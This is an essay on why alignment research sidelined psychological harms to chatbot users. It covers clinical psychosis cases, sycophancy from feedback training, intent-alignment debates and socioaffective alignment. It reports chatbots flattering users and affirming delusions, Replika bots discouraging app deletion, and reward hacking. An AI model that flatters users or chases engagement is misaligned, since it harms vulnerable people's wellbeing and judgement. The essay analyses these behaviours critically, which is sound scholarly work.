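# Why alignment researchers classed psychological harms to chatbot users as near-term issues

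## The harms, the two research communities and the classification

User-facing psychological harm is harm to a chatbot user's beliefs, feelings, relationships or judgement that arises from the conversation itself. For years, many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, treated this kind of harm as outside their field. They called it a near-term issue or left it to the neighbouring field of AI ethics. However, some alignment researchers wrote about dangers to users well before chatbots had a mass audience.

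### A case, and four terms

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describes one of the better documented cases. "Ms. A", a woman of 26, had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no history of psychosis or mania. She worked in medicine and knew from experience how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work. Short of sleep after a long stretch on call, she began using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she thought he might have left a digital version of himself for her to find. Over another sleepless night she pressed the chatbot for traces of him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". In some replies the chatbot wrote that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness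 was not possible. In others it listed his "digital footprints", described "digital resurrection tools" as already emerging, and assured her that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she began using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after she lost sleep on a trip, the delusions returned and she spent three more days in hospital.

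Pierre and colleagues read the chat logs and concluded that the chatbot played "a facilitating or mediating role" in Ms. A's first episode. They also acknowledged that she had a mood disorder, a stimulant prescription, severe sleep loss and a self-described leaning towards magical thinking, and that her second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. The case therefore can't show that the chatbot caused her illness, but the logs contain messages in which it affirmed a delusion as the delusion was forming.

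Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as feelings, understanding or loyalty to an AI system. Despite her technical knowledge, Ms. A named the chatbot "Alfred", after Batman's butler, following her first stay in hospital, and talked with it at length "to see if the boy liked me". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The chatbot's reassurance that Ms. A was not crazy is a plain example. Anthropomorphism probably strengthens the effect of sycophancy, because a user who feels a connection with the chatbot keeps talking to it. Josh Au Yeung, a neurology registrar whom Clegg (2025) interviewed for *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, remarked that anyone would run from a stranger in the street who behaved so sycophantically.

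Two further terms concern dependence, and a second patient described both from the inside. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, reported on a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He refused the antipsychotic that doctors prescribed in the emergency department, and cited the chatbot's advice as a reason. Looking back, he explained that years of reliable use at home and at work had led him to trust it. This is overreliance: trusting or depending on a system more than its reliability, or the user's own interest, warrants. His trust may have been sound for the tasks on which he had formed it; it was badly misplaced on the question of whether he was manic. He also wrote that he had become attached to the chatbot and "dependent on the feedback", and had stopped listening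 to family, friends and doctors. Emotional reliance is the name for that condition, in which someone depends on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that harms them or displaces other people. (Shah and Morrin thought the drugs a likelier cause of the episode than the chatbot.)

### The status of "AI psychosis"

Newspapers and some clinicians call such cases "AI psychosis", a shorthand that isn't a category in any diagnostic manual. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, reports that the San Francisco psychiatrists prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because they don't know which way the causation runs. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of an illness already under way; one of the psychiatrists compares it to a patient taking a lot of showers when he is becoming manic. It could instead cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have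 stayed well, or hasten or worsen an illness in someone already predisposed. Clegg adds that people now also use the term "AI psychosis" for unhealthy romantic attachments, self-harm and suicide, none of which need involve psychosis.

Hospital records give some idea of how common these harms are. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes on 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had made psychosis worse, or 0.013% of all the patients. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and had set off new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. However, 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic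 episode, so the existing symptoms were often recent.

The count is probably low, since a keyword search finds only the chatbot use that clinicians recorded. Bergson and colleagues say the count converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. I would not rely on that agreement, because OpenAI's figure covers users with possible symptoms from any cause, while the hospital's covers patients whose symptoms a chatbot apparently worsened.

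Psychosis is the extreme end of a wider range of harms. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a preprint on systems whose design invites users to treat them as caring social partners, also covers false beliefs that a system affirms to stay agreeable, distress or dependency that deepens, displaced human relationships, weakened judgement, and failures to interrupt self-harm. It attributes the harm to the pattern of the exchange, since each reply could be fluent, warm and appropriate on its own while the sequence changed what the user believed and whom they turned to.

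### Training on human feedback

That point about sequences matters because of how developers make chatbots. They first train a language model on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Developers then train it on human feedback, adjusting it towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. The further one answer's score is above another's, the more likely a rater should be to prefer it. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

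The procedure therefore optimises for approval, which is only a proxy for what is good for the user. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly and training will push the chatbot towards it, even if nobody at the company intended this. When raters judge only a single reply or a short exchange, their scores don't reflect harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

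Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) also defines the behaviour in terms of approval, as a model's single-minded pursuit of it. It lists as open questions whether companies have checked their training data for rewards for agreement, and how much the wish to keep paying users has influenced releases. López González writes more definitely that agreeableness is by design, to boost engagement. Training on human feedback could produce sycophancy with or without that intention, so the behaviour alone doesn't show whether it was intended.

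### AI safety, alignment and AI ethics

Two overlapping research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, were in a position to address these harms. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places his own work mostly in AI safety, describes both in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He writes that AI safety concentrates on what happens once AI systems become capable enough to rival humanity for control. Its characteristic concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to ensure such systems have goals compatible with ours. AI ethics deals with more down-to-earth risks from present-day technology. Häggström's examples are bias, deepfakes and misinformation, intellectual property, privacy and energy consumption.

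Harm to a chatbot user's mind appears in neither description. Häggström gives examples rather than a full list, so the omission is only limited evidence, but it does suggest that both fields could easily overlook the subject. He comes closest to it when discussing safety, where he argues that an AI system without robots could still act on the physical world by deceiving and manipulating people. He is concerned there with manipulation as a means to a takeover, and does not discuss how it affects the people manipulated.

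Häggström calls the distinction between the fields "sometimes convenient" and says it reflects a real division of labour. He also notes that many writers have stressed grey areas and continuities, which have become particularly conspicuous in the study of large language models, the technology in which the harms to users arise.

People often describe the same division as one between near-term and long-term issues, but these labels combine several different distinctions. Häggström would drop them. In 2020, the most respected forecast of transformative AI had a median about three decades away, and by 2024 many estimates had fallen to single-digit years. He argues that calling something "long-term" is confusing when leading experts think it may happen this decade. He is objecting to the label for his own field's subject, and says much less about "near-term", the label given to harms like Ms.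 A's.

### What was on record in 2021

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) set out 21 risks in six areas nearly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper's fifth area, human-computer interaction harms, concerns people who trust a conversational system too much or treat it as human.

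Weidinger and colleagues reasoned that people associate natural language with other people, so a fluent system leads users to infer further human traits, such as empathy, a stable identity and rational judgement. Users then trust the system too much, and may ask it for psychotherapy or act on its output without checking it. This can happen without users mistaking the chatbot for a person. The researchers cite a finding that people responded more socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew these were machines. In their invented example, an anxious, sad user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the system claims to be a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy.

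A separate entry covers exploitation of trust. Users confide in a system they see as human-like, and its operator could use what they reveal to build addictive applications. Weidinger and colleagues also compared chatbots with video platforms' recommender systems, and warned that a chatbot tuned to similar metrics might encourage excessive use and reduce well-being.

They foresaw the general problem but not its severity. They marked both risks as "anticipated", meaning that further analysis was needed to establish how likely and how serious they were, and described research on how people interact with powerful language agents as sparse. Their entry on anthropomorphism gives disappointment as its example of psychological harm, which is much less serious than being hospitalised involuntarily. Their account of the mechanism may also be partly wrong. Pierre and colleagues cite later work in which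 people's trust in language models depended on how intelligent they thought the models were, rather than how human, so a user can rely too heavily on a chatbot as a source of answers without treating it as a friend.

Weidinger and colleagues, for their part, kept to the division of labour by excluding risks that depended on capabilities several years away. They pointed to the AI safety literature for some of these risks. But some of the co-authors were alignment researchers. Geoffrey Irving had proposed debate between AI systems as a method of alignment, and Zac Kenton had led a paper on the alignment of language agents that same year.

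### What there is to explain

Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation of why these harms stayed at the edge of alignment research. There were four other reasons, which often worked together. First, a narrow definition of alignment could exclude them. In Paul Christiano's narrow sense, a system is aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants, so a chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking may be perfectly aligned with the company that runs it. Second, some researchers saw early that human values and judgement could fail even under the influence of a well-meaning AI, but left the problem for later. Third, researchers put preventing extinction ahead of harms that looked smaller or that other people were already working on. Fourth, the two communities largely worked, published and raised money separately.

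Few alignment researchers wrote outright that harm to users was not their problem. When Häggström looked for safety researchers telling ethicists to lower their profile, he found little beyond the occasional snide remark and a few comparisons of how important the issues were. In one comparison, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considered the replacement of humanity by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but insisted that people confront those urgently too. Much of the evidence for the classification is therefore what definitions and research agendas left out. An omission is weaker evidence than a statement, because a team may leave out a subject that colleagues are already working on.

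*Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of a team to align superintelligent systems with human intent, lists "addiction and overreliance" with misuse, disinformation and bias among the risks that the company's other work, rather than the new team's, was meant to understand and mitigate.

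## Alignment defined by what the system is trying to do

Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition of alignment by intent in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), five years before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. He called an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano worked at OpenAI when he wrote it and had helped develop training on human feedback. People on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers hold much of their debate, were still linking to his definition in September 2026.

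### Motives and mistakes

Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as she can to do what her employer wants. Such an assistant is aligned with him even if she misunderstands an instruction, overlooks a side effect, or doesn't realise that he would mind it. More knowledge or ability would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because alignment in this sense depends on her motives. The alignment problem is then to get an AI to try to do the right thing, and working out which thing is right is a separate problem.

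Christiano made this precise with a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose an AI goes out to buy apples for its operator because it believes he likes them, but he prefers oranges. The sentence "the AI is trying to get what he wants" is false if read *de re*, as a claim about the particular thing he wants, because that thing is oranges and the AI is trying to get apples. Read *de dicto*, the sentence means that the AI aims to get whatever he wants, which is true even though the AI is wrong about what that is. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, so by his definition this AI is aligned.

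Christiano also wrote that an aligned AI can make moral or psychological errors, and that fixing them isn't part of alignment except where the fix is needed to get the AI to try to do what its operator wants. A chatbot that tries to comfort a lonely person but misjudges how months of constant reassurance will affect her seems to be making a psychological error of this kind.

Christiano granted that a broader definition would be defensible, but he liked it less because it would include many more problems that he thought much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. When a reader asked which problems he meant, he gave a partial list in the comments that included AI that speeds up physical technology faster than diplomacy or philosophy, AI that helps with social control or manipulation, and AI that puts great power in the hands of small groups. These problems affect whole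 civilisations. He did not list harm to one person from a conversation, probably because it did not come to mind rather than because he had weighed it and found it less urgent.

### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later joined DeepMind, restated the idea in a comment that several readers found clearer than the post. He contrasted two ways of dividing the work. In the older one, researchers define the behaviour they want and then build a system that optimises for it. In the one he took from Christiano, they get a system to try to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

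Shah preferred the motivation-competence split mainly because it put the major, urgent difficulty into the motivation half. A system that tries to help may still make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause, for example, human extinction. He also thought failures would be less severe under this split. If researchers define the target slightly wrong and a powerful system optimises for it, the result can be very bad, because a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about when it is optimised hard (Goodhart's law). Incompetence, he argued, probably leads to small problems. Ordinary life also offered a proof of concept, since people often do try to help one another, whereas nobody can write down the best possible behaviour for someone else's goals, let alone carry it out.

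He also listed drawbacks. Few people had worked on the split, and it was informal, whereas the older approach drew on the mathematics of expected utility.

In this argument, "small" means small compared with extinction, and a user's breakdown is small by that standard. But Shah was describing the size of a single mistake. A company serves the same model to everyone, so a misjudgement about lonely or sleepless people recurs among such users, and ChatGPT alone was approaching 200 million daily users by August 2025. Many small errors would still not amount to extinction, but together they could do much more harm than the phrase "small problems" suggests.

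It was also unclear whether the definition applied to chatbots at all. Christiano noted that alignment becomes hard to talk about for systems of very low capability. Later in the same discussion, Shah went further and said that probably every system then built with deep learning was too weak for talk of its "motivation" to be coherent. Anyone who accepted this would not have looked for alignment failures in the chatbots of the day, since on this view they had no motives that could be bad. Today's models are far more capable, and researchers now talk freely about what the models are trying to do.

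### One injury, four causes

Suppose a woman who lives alone talks to a companion chatbot every evening. After some months, she stops answering her friends and panics when the service is down. She is clearly emotionally reliant on the chatbot, but whether the chatbot is aligned depends on how that reliance came about and on who counts as the operator.

| Why she became dependent | If the operator is the company | If the operator is the user |
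|---|---|---|
| The company wanted engagement, and the chatbot pursues it | Aligned | Misaligned |
| The company wanted her to be well, and the chatbot misjudges what would help | Aligned, but not competent | Aligned, but not competent |
| The company wanted her to be well, but training produced a chatbot that chases approval | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| She asked for flattery, and the chatbot supplies it | Aligned, if the company wants users to get what they ask for | Depends on what "wants" means |

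If the company wanted engagement, a chatbot that seeks it is doing its job. Christiano's definition refers to a single H without specifying who that is. In the comments he sometimes wrote "user" where the post has "operator", which suggests that he was picturing an assistant whose owner and user are the same person. With a commercial chatbot, the owner is a company and the user is someone else. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the chief executive of Replika, which makes companion chatbots, asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises. If a company wants that product, its chatbot belongs in the first row.

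A chatbot that misjudges what would help a user is like an assistant who buys apples for someone who likes oranges. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots eased loneliness and gave some users support that helped keep them from suicide, so a well-meaning system could reasonably expect more conversation to help the user. The remedy would be better knowledge of psychology, which on Christiano's account would make the chatbot a better assistant without making it more aligned.

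The chatbot that chases approval is the only case in the table in which the system isn't trying to do what the operator wants, no matter who counts as the operator. Alignment researchers would recognise it as an alignment problem. But Christiano warned against equating a system's motive with the objective its developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that doesn't mean humans are motivated to maximise it. Similarly, training that rewarded approval doesn't prove that the chatbot pursues approval. It may be trying to help but have learned, mistakenly, that a helpful assistant agrees, in which case it belongs in the row above. The woman's chat logs might not show which case hers was, because they could be identical in both.

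Whether a chatbot is aligned when it gives the user the flattery she asked for depends on what "wants" means. Christiano explained in the comments that he meant an idealised and hard-to-define sense of wanting, closer to what a person would want if she had noticed the considerations that matter to her. In that sense, a chatbot that simply obeys the request isn't trying to do what she wants, while one that has wrongly concluded that she would endorse the flattery on reflection is aligned but mistaken. If "wants" instead meant what she wants at this moment, the obedient chatbot would be aligned with her. Christiano said in the post that "what H wants" was an even more troublesome phrase than "trying", and that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem.

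So the narrow definition still left room to consider a user's deeper interests. Much then depended on how far researchers took up the clarification, and it was easiest to use a person's expressed preferences as a proxy for what she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises treating human values as preferences to satisfy. It argues, among other things, that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, provides no test of which preferences are acceptable. If an engineer models the woman as a set of preferences and flattery ranks high among them, nothing in the model marks that preference as suspect.

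The injury is the same in all four rows. Christiano's definition classifies it by cause, which is often useful to an engineer because different causes need different remedies. A company that wanted engagement needs different incentives, for example, whereas one whose training went wrong needs to change the training. But for someone who wants to know whether chatbots are hurting people, the definition splits one harm into several categories, most of which fall outside alignment.

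### Whether the definition set priorities

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about AI risk for many years, thought Shah's explanation was very good. But he objected that the split moved problems he considered crucial and urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", which suggested that they mattered less. He had in mind helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. He was happy to use the split to break a large problem into parts, but he denied that it also separated urgent problems from less urgent ones. He wrote that even using "alignment" in Christiano's sense made him feel that he was agreeing to Christiano's priorities.

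Christiano largely conceded this point. He replied that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research by implication, and that he should not have written the sentence about less urgent problems. He didn't think it obvious that alignment was a higher priority than the problems Dai had named. He kept the definition itself because he wanted to discuss a conceptually separate problem on its own. Shah likewise said he would support using the split without any implication about urgency, though he suspected that implication was by then quite hard to remove.

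Shah also admitted that when he wrote his original comment, he had not even been thinking about problems like Dai's, because he filed them under "strategy" by default. This is an unusually plain description of how a category can keep a subject out of view, but Shah is one researcher, and Dai's problems are not the same as emotional reliance on a chatbot.

Part of the dispute was over which problem the word "alignment" should refer to. Dai pointed out that Arbital, a website where people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained their ideas, defined AI alignment as the whole problem of developing advanced machine intelligences so that running them has good results in the world. He proposed calling the narrow problem "AI motivation". Christiano answered that most people who said "alignment" already meant the narrow problem, that "motivation" would strike readers as aggressively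 anthropomorphic, and that "beneficial AI" would work for the broad one. He also quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had wanted a term that kept attention on engineering and let people work through technical questions without getting drawn into debates about bad actors or everyday machine ethics, which he thought tended to derail the discussion.

That is a reasonable aim for a technical vocabulary. It also means that at least one person who shaped the use of "alignment" meant the word partly to keep ethics at a distance.

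Christiano later adopted the more exact name "intent alignment". People kept ranking problems by category after the exchange. The LessWrong post *alignment is not all you need* describes a framing in which AI systems' mistakes call for caution but are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe outside specific contexts, existing measures can deal with most misuse, and misalignment is the hard problem that nobody is sure how to solve. The post warns that this framing can obscure large challenges that would remain even if researchers solved alignment perfectly. A harmful conversation with a chatbot would normally count as a mistake, the category that causes the least alarm.

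### Whether a chatbot's intent can be read at all

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical guarantees for learning systems, had a different objection to the definition. She thought intent alignment was too ill-defined to build on. To the extent that it was well defined, she thought it was too weak to address the urgent core of the problem, because a system could try to help and still make mistakes in the form of elaborate plans with catastrophic results for the user.

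Kosoy's everyday example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person values by watching what they do. If its assumptions about human behaviour are poor, it may infer something entirely wrong. She asked when such a system is still trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken about what that is, and when it is optimising for something unrelated. The answer seemed to her to depend on both the algorithm and how an observer interprets it.

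Shah agreed that some cases were ambiguous, but he thought that with full information about a situation, it would usually be fairly clear whether a system was aligned. He would call Kosoy's system, as she described it, misaligned. He also thought that an interpretation of what an algorithm does can be good evidence about its safety even if it isn't a proof. More fundamentally, he argued that an imperfect target we can reach can be better than a perfect one that may be out of reach. In his example, somebody will toss a coin 21 times, and you must say whether heads or tails came up more often. One machine is easy to build but misreads each toss with a probability of 1%. Another reads every toss perfectly, but you have only an even chance of finishing it in time. The first machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, while relying on the second, and guessing if it isn't ready, gives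 the right answer 75% of the time.

This argument is a good defence of a research strategy against catastrophe. It is less useful to anyone who has to decide about a deployed chatbot, because they lack full information. They can't tell from the woman's chat logs or her injury whether the chatbot misjudged her or sought her approval. Kosoy's preferred standard was a bound on regret, which is roughly the gap between how well things go for the user and how well they could have gone. She had catastrophes in mind, not companion chatbots, but a standard of that type would count misjudgement and approval-seeking alike, because it measures what the user loses.

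Dai raised a related difficulty that applies closely to chatbots. He imagined a perfect imitation of a sincerely helpful person, connected to a far more powerful question-answering system. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the powerful system working towards something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence. When pressed about the combined system, he said it didn't really have a single motivation, but if he had to choose, he would say it failed on motivation. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. Dai took this to mean that whether a system is aligned depends on its situation as well as on the system itself.

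The situation a chatbot responds to keeps changing during a long conversation. Ms. A's chatbot told her in some replies that it could never replace her brother and in others that digital resurrection was coming. If alignment varies with the situation, there is no single answer to whether that model was aligned, and a test using short, sober prompts would have covered only some of the situations that mattered.

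### Broader definitions, and what researchers studied under them

Christiano's definition was never the only one. In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of a philosopher's book on the subject, Nyrup (2026) gives the standard meaning of value alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue goals or encode values that in some sense match human values and interests. Because it includes interests, this definition can cover a person who likes what is bad for her. Nyrup also places the concept within AI ethics broadly, so the term has never been limited to AI safety.

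Two broader accounts were influential among the people who went on to build chatbots. The first was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which Christiano wrote with Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, and four others. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, for example when developers give a system the wrong objective. Nobody had to establish what a system was trying to do to call its behaviour an accident. Emotional reliance would have counted as an accident if it arose because a chatbot misjudged its user or chased approval, but not if a company deliberately cultivated it.

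However, the paper's running example was a cleaning robot. As Kirk and colleagues recount, one version of the robot learns to knock over vases so that it can earn more reward for cleaning up the mess. This is reward hacking, which means maximising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A chatbot that earns high ratings by agreeing with people has the same problem, but readers are unlikely to make that connection from the example of a cleaning robot. The paper was also meant to identify problems on which engineers could run experiments.

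In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" that an aligned language model assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. An assistant that psychologically harms its users clearly fails to meet this definition. Flattery is not honest, and an assistant that leaves someone isolated is neither helpful nor harmless, whatever it was trying to do. Askell and colleagues also asked that an assistant recognise when it was giving sensitive or consequential advice and take appropriate care.

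The definition therefore covered these harms, but researchers using it mostly measured other things. The paper's account of harmlessness focused on offensive or discriminatory language and on refusing to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. The paper tested whether models preferred the better of two responses to a prompt. This test, like the ratings used in training, misses harm that builds up slowly. Kirk and colleagues observe that much of what scientists know about how people interact with computers, from early experiments in the 1990s to recent efforts to collect people's preferences about language models, comes from single sessions. They add that surprisingly little empirical research has examined how people's preferences drift under an AI's influence.

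Christiano's narrow definition of alignment gave researchers a principled reason not to study psychological harms to chatbot users. But researchers who used broad definitions mostly didn't study these harms either, probably because they only had the means to test single replies. This weakens the case that Christiano's definition was the main reason for the neglect.

### Psychosis as evidence about goals

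Cases like Ms. A's reopened the argument about what counts as an alignment failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI discuss these cases in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to their new book arguing that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. They call the harm to vulnerable people tragic but say it isn't why they discuss the cases. They are interested because chatbots encourage delusions while seeming to know better, and keep doing so while their developers try to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that AI systems end up pursuing strange things that no developer intended.

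Their argument uses an imaginary man called John. John agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad, and that telling someone on the verge of psychosis that he is a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. He then tells exactly that to friends who are on the verge of psychosis. Nobody should give John great power, whether or not his friends would have broken down without him. Applied to a chatbot, the argument relies only on what the chatbot says, so it does not depend on whether chatbots cause breakdowns, which the clinical evidence has not settled.

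The argument is weakest where it moves from John to a chatbot. When John states a principle and acts against it, we conclude that he doesn't care about it. A language model that describes good practice when asked but departs from it late in a long conversation may not care, or it may have failed to recognise that the principle applied. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe the case of Allan Brooks, whom one chatbot had led into a delusion and who escaped it partly by consulting another. The second chatbot, starting fresh, immediately identified the claims as ungrounded, but when *New York Times* journalists tested whether it could fall into the same behaviour as the first, it did. We would expect this pattern equally from a system that doesn't care and from one whose judgement worsens as a conversation goes on, so the behaviour again doesn't show whether motivation or competence has failed.

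A post on LessWrong reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kind of behaviour. It granted that one could call this a failure of alignment, but argued that in an important sense it was a success. Developers trained chatbots to be warm and enthusiastic, and they are. The AI company xAI released a companion character with instructions to be extremely jealous, and it was. People want these things the way they want to scroll through bad news for hours or join a cult. The post called this much closer to real alignment with human values than the traditional nightmare of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, but added that the systems are now good enough at pleasing people for the remaining misalignment to do damage.

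Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the post about whether developers got what they trained for. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers never do, because training yields brittle stand-ins for the goal. The post says that they did, and that they trained for approval. Some of the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares collect supports the post's view. They quote OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, in which the company reported that it had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts written to provoke them, and that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. If users are less satisfied when a model stops flattering them, they were rewarding something that the flattery provided.

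Those figures also show that changing the training changed the behaviour, though only partly, and only on the company's own test. Yudkowsky and Soares don't see this as a problem for their view, because they expect companies to eventually suppress most of the visible symptoms without fixing the underlying cause. They may be right, but this means that success in reducing chatbot-induced psychosis wouldn't count against their view, so the episode can't be strong evidence for it either.

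Yudkowsky and Soares treat the chatbots' behaviour as central to alignment, but they set aside the injury to users as a topic for someone else. An alignment researcher could accept everything they say and study chatbots' goals for years without ever asking what helps a harmed user recover.

### Judging the relationship with the user

Kirk and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, want to change what counts as alignment. They argue that standard methods assume that what a person wants is stable, fixed in advance and independent of the AI. Developers specify the person's goals, then collect feedback to check whether the system is meeting them. A lasting relationship with a chatbot can disrupt both steps by changing what the person wants and how they perceive and rate what they get. For example, a woman who talks to her companion chatbot every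 evening might come to want more of it and rate it more highly, which would shift both of the measures that should reveal a problem in the chatbot's favour.

Kirk and colleagues instead propose socioaffective alignment, which means judging a system by how it behaves within the social and psychological world it creates with its user. They most want to prevent "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social and emotional cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. Examples include sycophancy and discouraging users from leaving, as some Replika chatbots did when users tried to delete the app. Kirk and colleagues connect this to corrigibility, the long-standing AI safety concern that a system should not resist being modified or shut down. Users' grief at losing a chatbot could make it harder to modify or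 shut down, even if the chatbot itself does not resist.

Intent matters much less to Kirk and colleagues than to Christiano or to Yudkowsky and Soares. They write that social reward hacking can emerge as a by-product of training or fit a company's plans to exploit its users, and that it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. Their paper opens with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to. Their test is how the relationship affects the user, and all four versions of the lonely user's story call for attention. They frame that test around three needs drawn from psychology: competence (mastering things for oneself), autonomy (making choices that are really one's own) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). A companion that eased her loneliness and made it easier for her to call her friends could pass.

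The paper is a proposal supported by older psychology and individual reports, and it calls for the studies of real conversations over time that are needed to apply it. It also brings back the question of which outcome is good for the user, which Christiano's definition had kept separate. Somebody has to decide when a chatbot should refuse a user's request, and whether a change in what they want is growth or damage. Kirk and colleagues suggest that some systems might deliberately make their help harder to get, so that users keep their own abilities. They acknowledge that a legitimate change in someone's preferences remains difficult to distinguish in practice from undue influence by the AI.

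## Risks to users' values and judgement, raised early and postponed

Wei Dai objected to how Christiano used the word "alignment", and he also published two short posts in December 2018 on what he called human safety problems. These are ways human values and judgement can fail when people meet new or heavily optimised inputs, even when those inputs come from a well-meaning AI. The archive of GreaterWrong (2018), another site for reading LessWrong, lists "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" under 16 December, with 102 points and 25 comments. Shah and Christiano both replied, and neither denied the problem, so their replies are good evidence of why researchers who accepted it still left it for later.

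### From failures of machines to failures of people

Dai started from two well-known weaknesses of machine learning. The first is adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately chosen to make a system fail. Changes to a photograph that are too slight for a person to notice, for instance, can lead an image classifier to name the wrong object. The second is distributional shift, which happens when a system receives inputs unlike those it learned from. A speech recogniser trained on adults may do badly with toddlers.

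Dai then applied the same reasoning to people. He described humans as a form of machine intelligence, made at least partly of modules that resemble machine learning and "designed" with little foresight. Their gut instincts come from a very narrow range of experience, so he saw no obvious reason to trust them outside it. He had previously assumed that people have the equivalent of software bugs, which appear in rare edge cases. Because of the analogy, he came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it.

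An AI could push people out of that region without meaning any harm. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might offer options that some part of human motivation can't resist, such as stronger versions of video-game and social-media addiction. While sincerely trying to help, it might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. And an AI that tries to find out what people most like is in effect searching for adversarial examples on their values, because it will find whatever gets the strongest response, whether or not people would endorse it on reflection. Dai granted that new addictions would appear without AI, but he expected AI to produce them faster than anyone could learn to handle them safely.

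Training on human feedback is already a search of this kind, so this part of the argument applies even without a powerful AI. The chatbot kept answering Ms. A when she was grieving and had barely slept, well outside the conditions in which her judgement normally worked.

The other problem Dai considered neglected was deliberate manipulation by AIs that serve somebody else. He thought attack would be easier than defence, because an attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in the attacker's favour, and AIs readily learn such objectives. A defender has to teach an AI to tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to distinguish them. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but this would also damage their moral development. The same asymmetry applies to companion chatbots,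 since a company can easily count how often a user comes back but would struggle to measure whether she is better off.

### Why the problem could wait

Dai asked in the comments why he seemed to be the first person to publicise such an obvious parallel. He said that machine-learning safety researchers had mostly not replied when he raised it with them earlier. One commenter answered that the subject was under-discussed but not new, and pointed to debates about whether people could safely play their part in Christiano's training schemes. Few people had framed it as machine-learning safety problems in humans, though, and the commenter thought that framing was productive.

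Shah gave the most candid answers. He was then a fifth-year PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, working with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, according to the host of the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*. He and his colleagues had discussed whether people have adversarial examples, but usually in vision rather than values. He had been applying the idea of distributional shift to many subjects since about May of that year, and had discussed how it applies to human values before Dai's posts appeared.

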